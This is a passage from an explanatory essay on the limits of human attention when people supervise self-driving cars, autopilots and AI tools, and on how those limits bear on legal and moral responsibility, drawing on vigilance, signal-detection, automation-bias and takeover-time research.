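# Limits of human attention in supervising autonomous machines, and what they mean for responsibility

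## What does supervising an autonomous machine ask of a person?

Supervising an autonomous machine means watching a system that acts on its own and stepping in when it goes wrong. A driver does this when the car steers and brakes for itself, a pilot does it with the autopilot on, and an office worker does it when checking an AI program's output before it goes to a customer. The supervisor is the person who has that job, whether a driver, pilot, operator or reviewer. How well the job goes also depends on the maker, which designs and sells the machine, and the deployer, the organisation that puts it to use and staffs its supervision.

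Supervisors sometimes miss the failure they were there to catch. Whether they are to blame depends partly on law and partly on facts about human attention that psychologists have studied for more than seventy years. The same factors help determine whether the supervisor, the maker or the deployer should pay for the harm.

### From operating to supervising

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called this kind of work supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) explains that, in the strict sense, a person sets the starting conditions, makes occasional adjustments and receives information from a computer, while the computer runs the process through its own sensors and motors. The computer measures, acts and measures again without waiting for the person. Sheridan and Hennessy compare this to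 managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back a summary of the results. The manager, like the supervisor of a machine, therefore sees the work mostly through that summary and cannot be aware of everything that happens.

They break the job into a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience. A pilot chooses a route, enters it into the autopilot, watches the flight, takes the controls if the autopilot misbehaves, and plans the next flight a little differently. The pilot monitors and makes small adjustments repeatedly, in quick succession, but uses what they learn to change their planning only at long intervals. The work becomes "intermittent more than continuous, cognitive more than perceptual-motor", so a person who used to steer now mostly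 makes judgments.

Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, traces the gradual shift from manual work to supervision through six stages. In the first, a person works directly on the task by hand. Displays and controls then come between the person and the task, and computers take over more of the work behind the displays. Eventually the machine can sense and act for itself, at first for short periods and later at a distance. In the last stage, one person supervises several such machines at once.

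Forms of supervision differ most in what happens when the person does nothing. In some systems, the person approves every action. For example, a doctor may decide whether to follow an AI program's treatment recommendation, and if the doctor does nothing, the patient does not get the treatment. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) describe such a clinician as a final safeguard after a long chain of decisions about design and deployment. The danger in these systems is that the person approves actions without thinking about them.

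In other systems the machine goes ahead unless the person stops it. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest case is a lift operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses a button to stop the doors from closing. If the operator is looking elsewhere, the doors close.

A person can also serve as a fallback, free to attend to something else until the machine signals for help. Some cars allow this in slow motorway traffic. The person then relies mostly on the machine to notice trouble first, and may never be alerted to a failure it does not detect.

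### What the driving levels require

For cars, SAE International's standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out these differences in six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). SAE International is a society of engineers, and carmakers and regulators now commonly use its levels. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most here because the person's job changes at each.

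At Level 2, partial driving automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but it can recognise only some events on the road. The driver must therefore watch for hazards the whole time, decide when the feature is suitable to use, and take over immediately when the situation requires it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the carmakers' trade body, adds that the need to take over can arise with or without warning.

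At Level 3, conditional driving automation, the car does all of the driving within set limits, such as stop-and-go traffic on a motorway. The person need not supervise it, but must remain receptive to a request to take over and respond in good time. They must also react to evident faults, such as a broken suspension part, that may not trigger a request. The car is supposed to issue the request early enough for the person to respond. If they do not, the car may do something crude, such as stopping in its lane, but the standard does not require a Level 3 car to get itself to safety.

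At Level 4 the person is a passenger. Within its limits, the car handles its own failures and, if nobody takes over, brings itself to what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, for example by pulling over. The standard gives the example of a user who has fallen asleep by the time the motorway ends.

PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a plain-language handout on the SAE levels, can mislead readers about Level 3. Its instruction up to Level 2 is "You must constantly supervise". From Level 3 upwards, its message is "You are not driving", even for people in the driver's seat. At Level 3, that is true only until the car signals them to take over.

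Two details of the standard matter for blame. First, the manufacturer determines a person's role through the design of the feature and the instructions that come with it. The person's behaviour does not change that role, so a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver, but is neglecting the job. Second, SAE International describes these roles as technical and expressly not legal. The levels record what a design requires of a person without establishing that people can do it.

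### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that often they cannot. Her five-page paper dealt mainly with industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Much of the later writing on the subject starts from it.

A designer may regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove them from the system. But designers make errors too, and the operator has to cope with those errors. The operator is also left with whatever tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, so the job becomes a somewhat arbitrary collection of tasks, perhaps with little support for any of them. The main ones are monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

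Monitoring is hard to sustain. Bainbridge, citing laboratory studies of vigilance (the ability to keep watching for rare signals), writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Engineers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Managers can require the operator to keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

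Even a fully alert operator would have difficulty checking the computer's decisions. The plant's owners installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than a person does, yet they ask a person to check them. The operator cannot follow the computer's reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge asks on what basis the operator is to accept or reject the computer's decisions if human judgement was not good enough to make them.

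Manual skill fades with disuse, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may have become a beginner again. On taking over, such an operator may overcorrect and set the process swinging, and may be unable to tell whether the fault or their own clumsy control is causing the swings. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, since people retrieve it more easily the more they use it. An operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Operators of manual plants would come to the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before a shift to get a feel for it. A person who has to take over from a machine in an emergency does not have that time, although emergencies demand more skill than ordinary running.

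Together, these steps lead to Bainbridge's paradox that automation leaves the operator with a task that only someone already in active control could do. The paradox also explains what she calls perhaps the final irony, that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge's paper is a short conceptual one, and its half-hour figure comes from laboratory studies in which people watched for rare signals. Driving a car or reviewing documents may be more or less engaging than that. Bainbridge also acknowledges that her argument is much weaker where alarms are frequent, because operators then get plenty of practice during normal work. It applies most strongly to machines that are good but not perfect. She suggested regular spells of hands-on control, practice on simulators, and automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap.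 For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

Her argument fits the driving levels fairly well. At Level 2, the driver must both monitor and take over when needed. Level 3 removes most of the monitoring, but the driver must still take over when needed and may not have been following the road. Level 4 is the first level that removes both tasks.

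### Four senses of responsibility

Calling a supervisor "responsible" for an accident can mean several things. Porter and colleagues distinguish four, drawing on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. To see the differences, suppose a delivery driver is using partial driving automation on a quiet motorway. After forty minutes her mind wanders. The van fails to recognise a stationary lorry, she brakes too late, and the crash injures the lorry's driver.

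Role responsibility is about whose job it was. The delivery driver's job was to watch the road and brake. The van's maker had duties in design, and her employer had duties in training. Porter and colleagues add that a role is appropriate only if it is clear, suits the context, does not conflict with the person's other duties, and is achievable in practice with the support available. For example, they consider it unrealistic to expect a person to take over an autonomous vehicle instantaneously.

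Causal responsibility concerns what brought about the crash. Porter and colleagues adopt a test that counts something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. The driver's late braking passes this test, and so does the software's failure to recognise the lorry. Porter and colleagues ask only whether someone was a cause. How much of the outcome a person's own actions determined is a separate question, as is whether they deserve blame.

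Moral responsibility requires more. The driver must have been a cause of the crash, able in practice to choose otherwise, and in a position to foresee what might follow. To deserve blame, she must also have fallen short of a standard of care that others could rightly expect of her. A driver who picks up her phone plainly meets these conditions, but it is much less clear that a driver does when her attention slips involuntarily.

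Legal responsibility concerns who faces punishment or has to pay. It can fall on people who did nothing wrong. If the delivery driver was negligent, the law may make her employer pay for the harm, which lawyers call vicarious liability. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper that builds on the same four senses, points out that the party that pays need not have helped cause the harm.

The van's software can have a task and can cause an outcome, but Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot bear moral or legal responsibility, because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. Any blame or liability has to go to people and institutions.

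### How the law assigns fault

Negligence is legal fault for failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, the injured lorry driver would have to show that the delivery driver owed him a duty of care, that she breached it, that the breach caused his injury, and that the injury was of a kind the duty was meant to guard against. Showing that she tried her best usually wouldn't clear her, because courts compare her conduct with what a reasonable person would have done.

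Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm whether or not one was at fault. Under strict product liability, the lorry driver could claim against the van's maker by proving that the van was defective and that the defect injured him, without proving that anyone at the company was careless. A defect can be a faulty part, a flawed design or an inadequate warning. Human limits matter here because a court may have to decide whether a feature is defective if it is safe only when its supervisor is more attentive than most people are.

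To convict someone of a crime, the state must generally prove both the prohibited conduct and a guilty state of mind, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. Some offences, many of them regulatory, need no guilty mind, and many legal systems also punish serious carelessness that kills. A driver who was watching a film is far more likely to be convicted than one who was looking at the road but failed to notice what was there.

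Comparative fault divides liability among the parties by their share of the fault. If a court set damages at $100,000 and put 30 per cent of the fault on the delivery driver and 70 per cent on the maker, their shares would be $30,000 and $70,000. The same rule reduces what injured people recover when they were partly to blame. A supervisor hurt by her own machine may therefore recover only part of her damages, or nothing in places that bar claimants whose share of the fault is too large.

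To find a breach of duty, or to settle on a figure like 30 per cent, a court needs some idea of how attentive the delivery driver should have been. The maker defined her role as watching the road throughout. By that standard, any lapse is a failure. This gives injured people a clear claim and drivers a reason to try harder, but it may also condemn people for failing to do something that almost nobody can keep up. If the court instead judges her by how real people perform after forty minutes with a machine that hardly ever fails, she may have done nothing wrong, and the injured man will need to hold someone else responsible for the crash. Should a supervisor's duty depend on what an ideal monitor would do, or on what real people can do?

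## How well do people watch a machine that rarely fails?

After a wartime failure, psychologists began to measure what real people can do. On long flights over the Bay of Biscay, British airmen watched radar screens for the blips that gave away German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to concentrate, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a book on tank crews and similar teams. Radar operators had been working eight-hour shifts, as Noyes notes in a short history of vigilance research.

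### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a plain white clock face. A pointer moved round it one step a second and occasionally skipped a step, and people had to report the skips. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* gives 12 skips in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 in half an hour, so roughly one movement in 100 or 150 was a skip.

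In *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth reported that people missed about 16 per cent of the skips in the first half-hour of a two-hour watch, about 26 per cent in the second and 28 per cent in the last. This decline in detecting rare signals over the course of a watch is called the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that, across many later experiments, the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

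The share of signals people detect at the start varies as much as how far it then falls. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces results from three laboratories that all used about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection fell from about 85 per cent to 75. In the other two, it started at around 70 per cent and ended slightly above 50. People were therefore missing signals from the first few minutes, before fatigue could explain much.

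Mackworth also tested remedies. A half-hour break after the first half-hour restored performance completely. In another version, people waited for a telephone message while they watched. It came after an hour and urged them to try harder, and their detection rose sharply. But telling people in advance that an aircraft would enter a danger zone, and to be on high alert when it did, made no difference. Klein and Feltmate attribute the improvement to the telephone interruption and say that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. This counts against the view that a missed signal shows a lack of effort.

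### Even an ideal observer misses faults

A supervisor can miss a fault because it looks like normal operation, or because it looks suspicious but not suspicious enough to report. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began using in the 1950s, distinguishes these two causes.

The theory supposes that every case leaves the supervisor with an impression of how fault-like it is. Faults usually leave stronger impressions than sound cases, but the two ranges overlap. The supervisor sets a criterion somewhere along the scale and reports everything above it. A reported fault is a hit, and a reported sound case is a false alarm. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the average fault and the average sound case, in standard deviations:

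d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Someone who reports 93.3 per cent of faults and wrongly reports 6.7 per cent of sound cases as faults has a d′ of 1.5 − (−1.5) = 3, which is a good score. Moving the criterion changes both rates but not d′.

Where should the criterion go? If a fraction p of cases are faulty, the observer who keeps total costs lowest reports a fault only when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a fault as from a sound case, where

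β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

As faults become rarer, (1 − p)/p grows and the ideal criterion rises with it.

Suppose a reviewer checks 100,000 letters that an AI program has written to customers, and one in 1,000 contains a serious error. The reviewer has a d′ of 3, never tires and sets the criterion perfectly. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, β is 999. If sound and faulty letters have equal spreads, the criterion is d′/2 + ln(β)/d′, or about 3.8 standard deviations above the average sound letter. The average faulty letter is only 3 standard deviations above the average sound one, so the reviewer misses most of the faulty letters.

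| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Ideal β | Faulty letters caught, out of 100 | Sound letters flagged, out of 99,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 999 | 21 | 7 |
| 100 times as high | 10 | 77 | about 1,170 |
| 1,000 times as high | 1 | 93 | about 6,680 |

If half the letters were faulty, and misses and false alarms were equally bad, the same reviewer would catch 93 per cent of the errors. The rarity of errors alone lowers that to 21 per cent. If the reviewer treats a miss as 1,000 times worse than a false alarm, the hit rate returns to 93 per cent, but the reviewer still misses the other 7 per cent and flags about 70 sound letters for every error caught.

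So even the ideal monitor against whom a court might measure a supervisor misses faults, and a single miss cannot show that the supervisor fell below that standard. But the example holds the quality of the evidence fixed, and a reviewer may raise d′ by reading each letter twice. An employer can ask reviewers to do this, provided it also gives them the time.

### Why detection falls during a watch

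Signal detection theory let researchers separate two possible explanations for Mackworth's result. As a watch goes on, people may become less able to tell signals from non-signals (lower sensitivity) or more reluctant to report signals (a stricter criterion). The first findings conflicted. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that the criterion became stricter while sensitivity held steady. That year Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor, who asked people to spot brief pauses in a steadily moving clock hand, found that sensitivity fell.

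A stricter criterion may be sensible, because a person who starts a watch expecting many signals and then sees few ought to demand more evidence before reporting one. According to Klein and Feltmate, Craig (1978) analysed 30 published studies and found strong support for this explanation. People began by overestimating how often signals would come, then reported fewer to match the real rate.

A loss of sensitivity is harder to describe as an adjustment. See and colleagues (1995) combined 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions and found a loss in the large majority of them, with an average effect of 0.73 standard deviations. Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) replied that much of this loss could be an artefact. Most people in these experiments make almost no false alarms, so if they grow more cautious, their hits fall but their false alarms hardly can. With false alarms stuck at 1 per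 cent, a drop in hits from 90 to 80 per cent lowers the calculated sensitivity (d′) from 3.6 to 3.2, whether people have become more cautious or worse at discriminating.

Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to pick out words for four-legged creatures. For one group, the other words included some creatures without four legs, which tempted people into false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to fall when they counted all the non-target words together. When they compared only the targets and the tempting words, the fall disappeared but the shift towards caution remained. Klein and Feltmate accept that floor effects can create a false loss of sensitivity, but they think Thomson and colleagues ignored too much of the older literature to dismiss the loss altogether.

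A third possible cause is that the person stops attending for a while. McCarley and Yamani (2021) varied the strength of the signals to separate lapses from the other two causes, and found evidence of all three. When Román-Caballero and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to a much larger set of data, lapses accounted for the apparent loss of sensitivity. This is probably the most relevant finding for a driver whose mind has wandered, because a driver can miss even a very obvious hazard during a lapse.

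Two kinds of theory try to explain why attention declines. According to underload theories, the task is so dull that people start responding without thinking, or their minds wander. According to depletion theories, watching is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than people can replace them. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews made the case for depletion in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008). People rate these tasks as demanding, and blood flow to the brain declines as the watch goes on.

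The boredom theory predicts that a harder task will lessen the decline in performance, and the depletion theory predicts that it will worsen it. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports evidence for both. Performance falls more steeply when events come faster, and in one experiment people who had to watch three displays at once got worse from the first signal. Yet in other experiments people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, though they still missed many signals. Later researchers found that extra mental demand helped only up to a fairly low level, beyond which the decline returned.

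Some theorists now combine the two. Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed in 2015 that the total supply of attention stays the same, but people gradually lose the control needed to keep it on the task, and the rest goes to mind-wandering. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation will cover every case. A bored supervisor may need something to do and an overloaded one may need relief, so an employer that mistakes one for the other could make supervision worse.

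### Rare targets are easy to miss

Rarity causes misses even when people work at their own pace and respond to every case, so long watches are only part of the problem. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005). In a laboratory version of luggage screening, people looked for tools among other objects in pictures. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one picture in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in 100 did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, or the prevalence effect.

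Signal detection theory predicts an effect in this direction. Baddeley and Colquhoun had found something similar in 1969, in a study that Klein and Feltmate discuss. People looked for a slightly larger disc in a row of six, and both hits and false alarms went up as the share of rows with a target rose from 2 to 36 per cent. Wolfe and Michael Van Wert added a second mechanism in 2010. When targets are rare, people want more evidence before saying yes, and they also give up the search sooner when they have found nothing.

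Some of the misses may be slips of the hand. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff argued in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) that people who press "no" hundreds of times in a row start pressing it too quickly. When people could correct their last answer, most of the effect went away. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) then gave people the same chance in a harder search, closer to airport screening, but people still missed rare targets.

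The best evidence that the effect matters at work comes from breast cancer screening. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, and missed 12 per cent. These were experts with strong reasons to find cancers. The readers in the second session knew they were in a study, so rarity may not account for the whole difference.

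Anyone who checks a reliable machine faces the same problem as these radiologists. As the machine improves, its faults become rarer, which makes the remaining ones easier to overlook. The total number of missed faults can still fall, because there are fewer to miss.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

In the experiments described so far, people did all the searching themselves. Supervisors often have other tasks to do while a machine searches for problems. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied this situation in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993).

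Forty people took part in two experiments with a simple flight simulator. In the main experiment, they kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. The participants had to catch the malfunctions it missed. The system caught 87.5 per cent of malfunctions throughout for some participants and 56 per cent for others, and for the rest it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes.

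People using the system with variable reliability caught 82 per cent of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 33 per cent for those using the system with constant reliability. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In the second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch, and they caught nearly all the malfunctions whether or not the reliability varied. The poor performance therefore required both constant reliability and other tasks to do at the same time.

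Much of the later writing on automation complacency builds on this result. The term means monitoring a reliable machine less than a stated standard requires, so that its failures go unnoticed. But even the better version of the system missed one malfunction in eight, which no airline would tolerate. Its users saw many failures in an hour, while a driver may go for months without seeing one. The experiment therefore provides rather little evidence about how well people watch machines that fail so rarely, and the prevalence results give no reason to expect people to do better with them.

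### Following the machine's advice, or its silence

Some machines also warn the supervisor or recommend what to do. Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking the evidence oneself. It leads to errors of omission, in which the person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which the person follows a wrong recommendation even though other evidence contradicts it.

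In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how well people catch a computer aid's mistakes. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft and responded to events on its gauges. Half of them also had a computer aid that was usually right, and the researchers told them that the gauges were always right. Students without the aid responded to 97 per cent of the events that the aid failed to mention, while students with it responded to 59 per cent. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the aid about 65 per cent of the time.

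The students with the aid had all the information that the others had, yet they did worse on these events because a machine was also monitoring. But the aid could prompt people about events they would have missed, so whether it helps on balance depends on how often it is right and how well people do without it.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes in a simulator study that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in 1998. Every pilot who received a false engine fire alert, with no other sign of a fire, shut the engine down. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that such an alert would not be enough to make them shut down an engine, and that they would only reduce it to idle. People's accounts of how they supervise a machine may be a poor guide to what they do, and the same may be true of an operator's signed promise to stay alert.

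Recent experiments have found the same pattern when people check the output of AI programs. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in the use of AI, six written cases to diagnose with advice from a large language model. One group got correct advice on every case. For the other group, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. The first group scored about 85 per cent and the second about 73 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

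The trial shows that doctors with recent training in AI let through errors that their medical knowledge should have helped them catch. The 14-point difference does not show that they would have done better alone, because the comparison group also had AI help, and that help was good. The errors were also not rare, since half the cases in the second group contained one.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 2,784 participants, in *Bias in the Loop* (2025). People reviewed AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. Some only had to flag wrong suggestions, while others also had to correct them. Those who had to make corrections accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because finding an error meant more work. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than people who liked it, and this attitude predicted performance better than age or other demographic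 factors. An online labelling task has much lower stakes than work in a hospital or driving on a motorway, but it resembles plenty of office review.

### An explanation based on attention

Researchers first studied complacency and automation bias separately. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought the two topics together in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review that explains both in terms of attention.

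Their model starts with a person's readiness to rely on a machine, which depends on the machine's reliability and consistency and on the person's own attitudes. When other tasks compete for attention, that readiness biases where the person's attention goes. The person looks at the raw evidence less often, or looks at it without taking it in. Either way, the person's picture of the situation becomes incomplete. As long as the machine works, nothing bad happens, so the person comes to believe that looking less is safe. When the machine fails, the person misses the failure or follows the wrong advice.

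The feedback is the most important part of the model. Each hour without a failure rewards the supervisor for shifting attention to other work, which is often a good use of it. A failure corrects this by lowering the supervisor's trust, which recovers slowly, but a machine that almost never fails provides almost no such corrections.

People can look at something without taking it in, which is also a problem for investigators. Some people who made errors of commission had opened the readings that contradicted the machine. A camera that tracks a driver's eyes can show that they were pointed at the road, but not whether the driver noticed the lorry.

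Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from the experiments that complacency appears mainly when people have several tasks at once, as in the 1993 study, and that it affects experts as well as novices. In one experiment, pilots with around 440 hours of flying detected more automation failures than non-pilots did, but both groups showed complacency. In another, experienced air traffic controllers used a device that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the device missed a conflict, far fewer controllers noticed it than when they worked without the device. They also found that practice alone did not remove complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. A second person did not reliably help either, since crews made these errors too.

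The conclusion about training may be too sweeping, because some kinds of training reduce some errors. But telling supervisors that the machine can fail is a weak remedy. The doctors in Pakistan had received 20 hours of AI training.

### Is complacency a fault?

In an accident report, "complacency" sounds like an accusation that the supervisor was too comfortable to bother looking. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this use of the word in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). A person with several things to watch has to divide their attention, and an optimal observer looks at each source only as often as necessary, which is seldom for a reliable source that changes slowly. Even someone who follows this optimal schedule will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears, and will miss it without having done anything wrong.

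On this view, to show that someone was complacent, a researcher must work out how often a good observer would look, and then show that the person looked less often than that. Missed failures alone are not enough. The 1993 experiment compared people with constant and variable machines, and people with one task and several, but it had no independent standard for how often anyone should have checked the gauges. Perhaps those with the variable machine checked too often, and their other work suffered.

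Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that terms like complacency are everyday labels treated as scientific explanations. Saying that a pilot missed a warning because of complacency redescribes the miss without identifying a mental process that produced it. The explanation is also hard to refute, because if the missed warning is itself the evidence of complacency, no missed warning could count against it. And the label is so broad that people apply it to almost any accident in which somebody failed to notice something.

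Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008, mainly defending the related concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. Researchers can measure each of these separately from task success, using behaviour, physiology and questionnaires, and can then make predictions that might turn out to be false. Trust, for example, can be high in someone who has not yet missed anything.

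The reply answers the charge that the whole field is circular. It is a weaker defense of how people use "complacency" after an accident, when often nobody has measured anything except the miss. It also doesn't answer Moray and Inagaki's objection, because even if we measure how often someone looks, we still need a standard for how often they should.

Later researchers have tried to supply one. Jennifer Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey (2008) gave people an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system. For each diagnosis, the researchers listed the readings needed to verify it and counted how many each participant opened before accepting the aid's answer. Opening too few counted as complacency, regardless of whether the aid's answer or the participant's decision turned out to be right.

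In a laboratory, researchers can calculate how a good observer would divide their attention, because they choose the faults and know which readings would reveal them. On a motorway, someone would have to decide how often a driver should check on a car that has behaved perfectly for the past 10,000 miles. Level 2 requires constant watching, but that doesn't settle the question, because nobody derived the requirement from such a calculation.

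## How quickly can a person take back control?

A supervisor who notices that a machine has failed still needs time to take control. The delivery driver in the first section may look up and see the stationary lorry, but she then has to work out what is happening, decide whether to brake or steer, and get her hands and feet to the controls. After forty minutes of watching the van drive itself, each of these may take her longer than usual. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. People who watch a machine do a job lose some of the awareness and skill they would have if they did it themselves, so they are slow to take over or cannot do it at all.

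### Situation awareness

Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, divides a person's grasp of events, which she calls situation awareness, into three levels. The driver perceives the lorry, understands that it is standing still in her lane, and projects that the van will hit it in a few seconds unless somebody brakes. If the driver doesn't see the lorry, she can't understand or project anything about it, but she can also see it and still fail to realise that it is standing still or that the van will hit it.

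Watching a machine can weaken all three levels. People look less often at whatever a reliable machine is handling, and Louw and colleagues describe how this shift in attention can impair drivers' ability to perceive, comprehend and predict events on the road. Understanding also suffers because a driver who is only watching no longer has to keep judging gaps and speeds. Projection becomes harder because the driver now has to predict the machine as well as the traffic. The delivery driver needs to know whether the van has detected the lorry, and she can't tell by looking at the road.

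One of the air accidents in Endsley's lectures may have involved this kind of mistake. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed while approaching Strasbourg, possibly because the crew entered a descent of 3,300 feet a minute when they wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. If so, the crew misunderstood what they had told the aircraft to do and failed to predict where it would go.

Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how automation affects awareness in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). People made navigation decisions using an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend or make decisions. Some kept most of the control and others left nearly everything to the program, which then failed. People with lower situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. Those using full automation had still perceived the relevant information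 but understood it less well, and the loss was smaller for people who had kept part of the job. Endsley and Kiris thought the change from active to passive processing was the most likely cause. If so, telling supervisors to keep looking would solve only part of the problem.

Which part of the job the machine takes over also matters. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber had 30 people carry out a simulated control task with different divisions of labour. While the computer was working, people benefited most from having it carry out the actions. When it failed, those who had not been carrying out the actions recovered less well.

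### More automation, worse recovery

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues looked for the same trade-off across 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). They ranked each system by its degree of automation, which is higher when the machine does more of a task or takes on its later stages, such as choosing an action and carrying it out. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but situation awareness got worse, and so did performance when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once machines moved beyond helping people interpret information and began choosing what to do.

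Some researchers argue that more automation helps people while it works but leaves them less able to recover when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning (2020) did not find the effect in a study of licensed nuclear plant operators in a realistic control-room simulator. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested it. How strong the trade-off is for experienced people doing complicated work therefore remains uncertain. Even if it is strong, more automation can make a system safer overall, as long as failures are rare enough to make up for the poorer recovery.

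### The steps of a takeover

Takeover time is the time from a machine's request for help, or its failure, to the person's first control action. Suppose a Level 3 car sounds an alarm while its driver is reading a message. He notices the alarm, looks up at the road, realises that a crashed car is blocking his lane, chooses between braking and changing lanes, and moves his hands and feet to the controls. His takeover time ends when he first brakes or steers, so it doesn't include the time he then needs to stabilise the car.

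Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, describe much the same sequence. Some of the experiments they reviewed recorded when drivers first moved their eyes, looked at the road, touched the wheel and took control. The physical steps can take a large share of the time. In one experiment, drivers took longer to move their arms from another task to the controls than to perceive and process the warning.

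The steps do not always come in order. A startled driver may grab the wheel before he understands why the alarm has sounded, so a short takeover time can be a sign of danger. According to Zhang and colleagues, several experiments found that drivers who had little time or a lot on their minds responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering harshly.

A Level 2 driver has a harder first step, because she may have to notice the problem without an alert. The delivery driver's van does not recognise the lorry, so it does not alert her. Her takeover time starts when the van fails to respond, and she may spend the first several seconds believing that nothing is wrong.

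### How long the first response takes

Zhang and colleagues combined 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments, which had 4,556 participants in total and were nearly all run in driving simulators. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, but they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Much of this variation came from what the researchers asked drivers to do, from braking for an obvious red stop sign to taking over before a 60-second countdown ended.

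To isolate the effects of particular conditions, Zhang and colleagues also compared averages within the same experiments.

| Change in conditions | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the car reaches its limit | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Looking at a task that leaves the hands free | 0.29 seconds slower |
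| Taking over for the second time instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| A sound as well as, or instead of, a visual warning | 1.41 seconds faster |

The results for closed eyes and warning sounds each come from five or fewer experiments. Age, perhaps surprisingly, had no consistent effect.

Drivers took longer to take over when they had more time, so a driver who took over slowly may have been able to do it faster. Someone with plenty of time may check the mirrors and sit up before taking the wheel, which is usually sensible. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so quickly.

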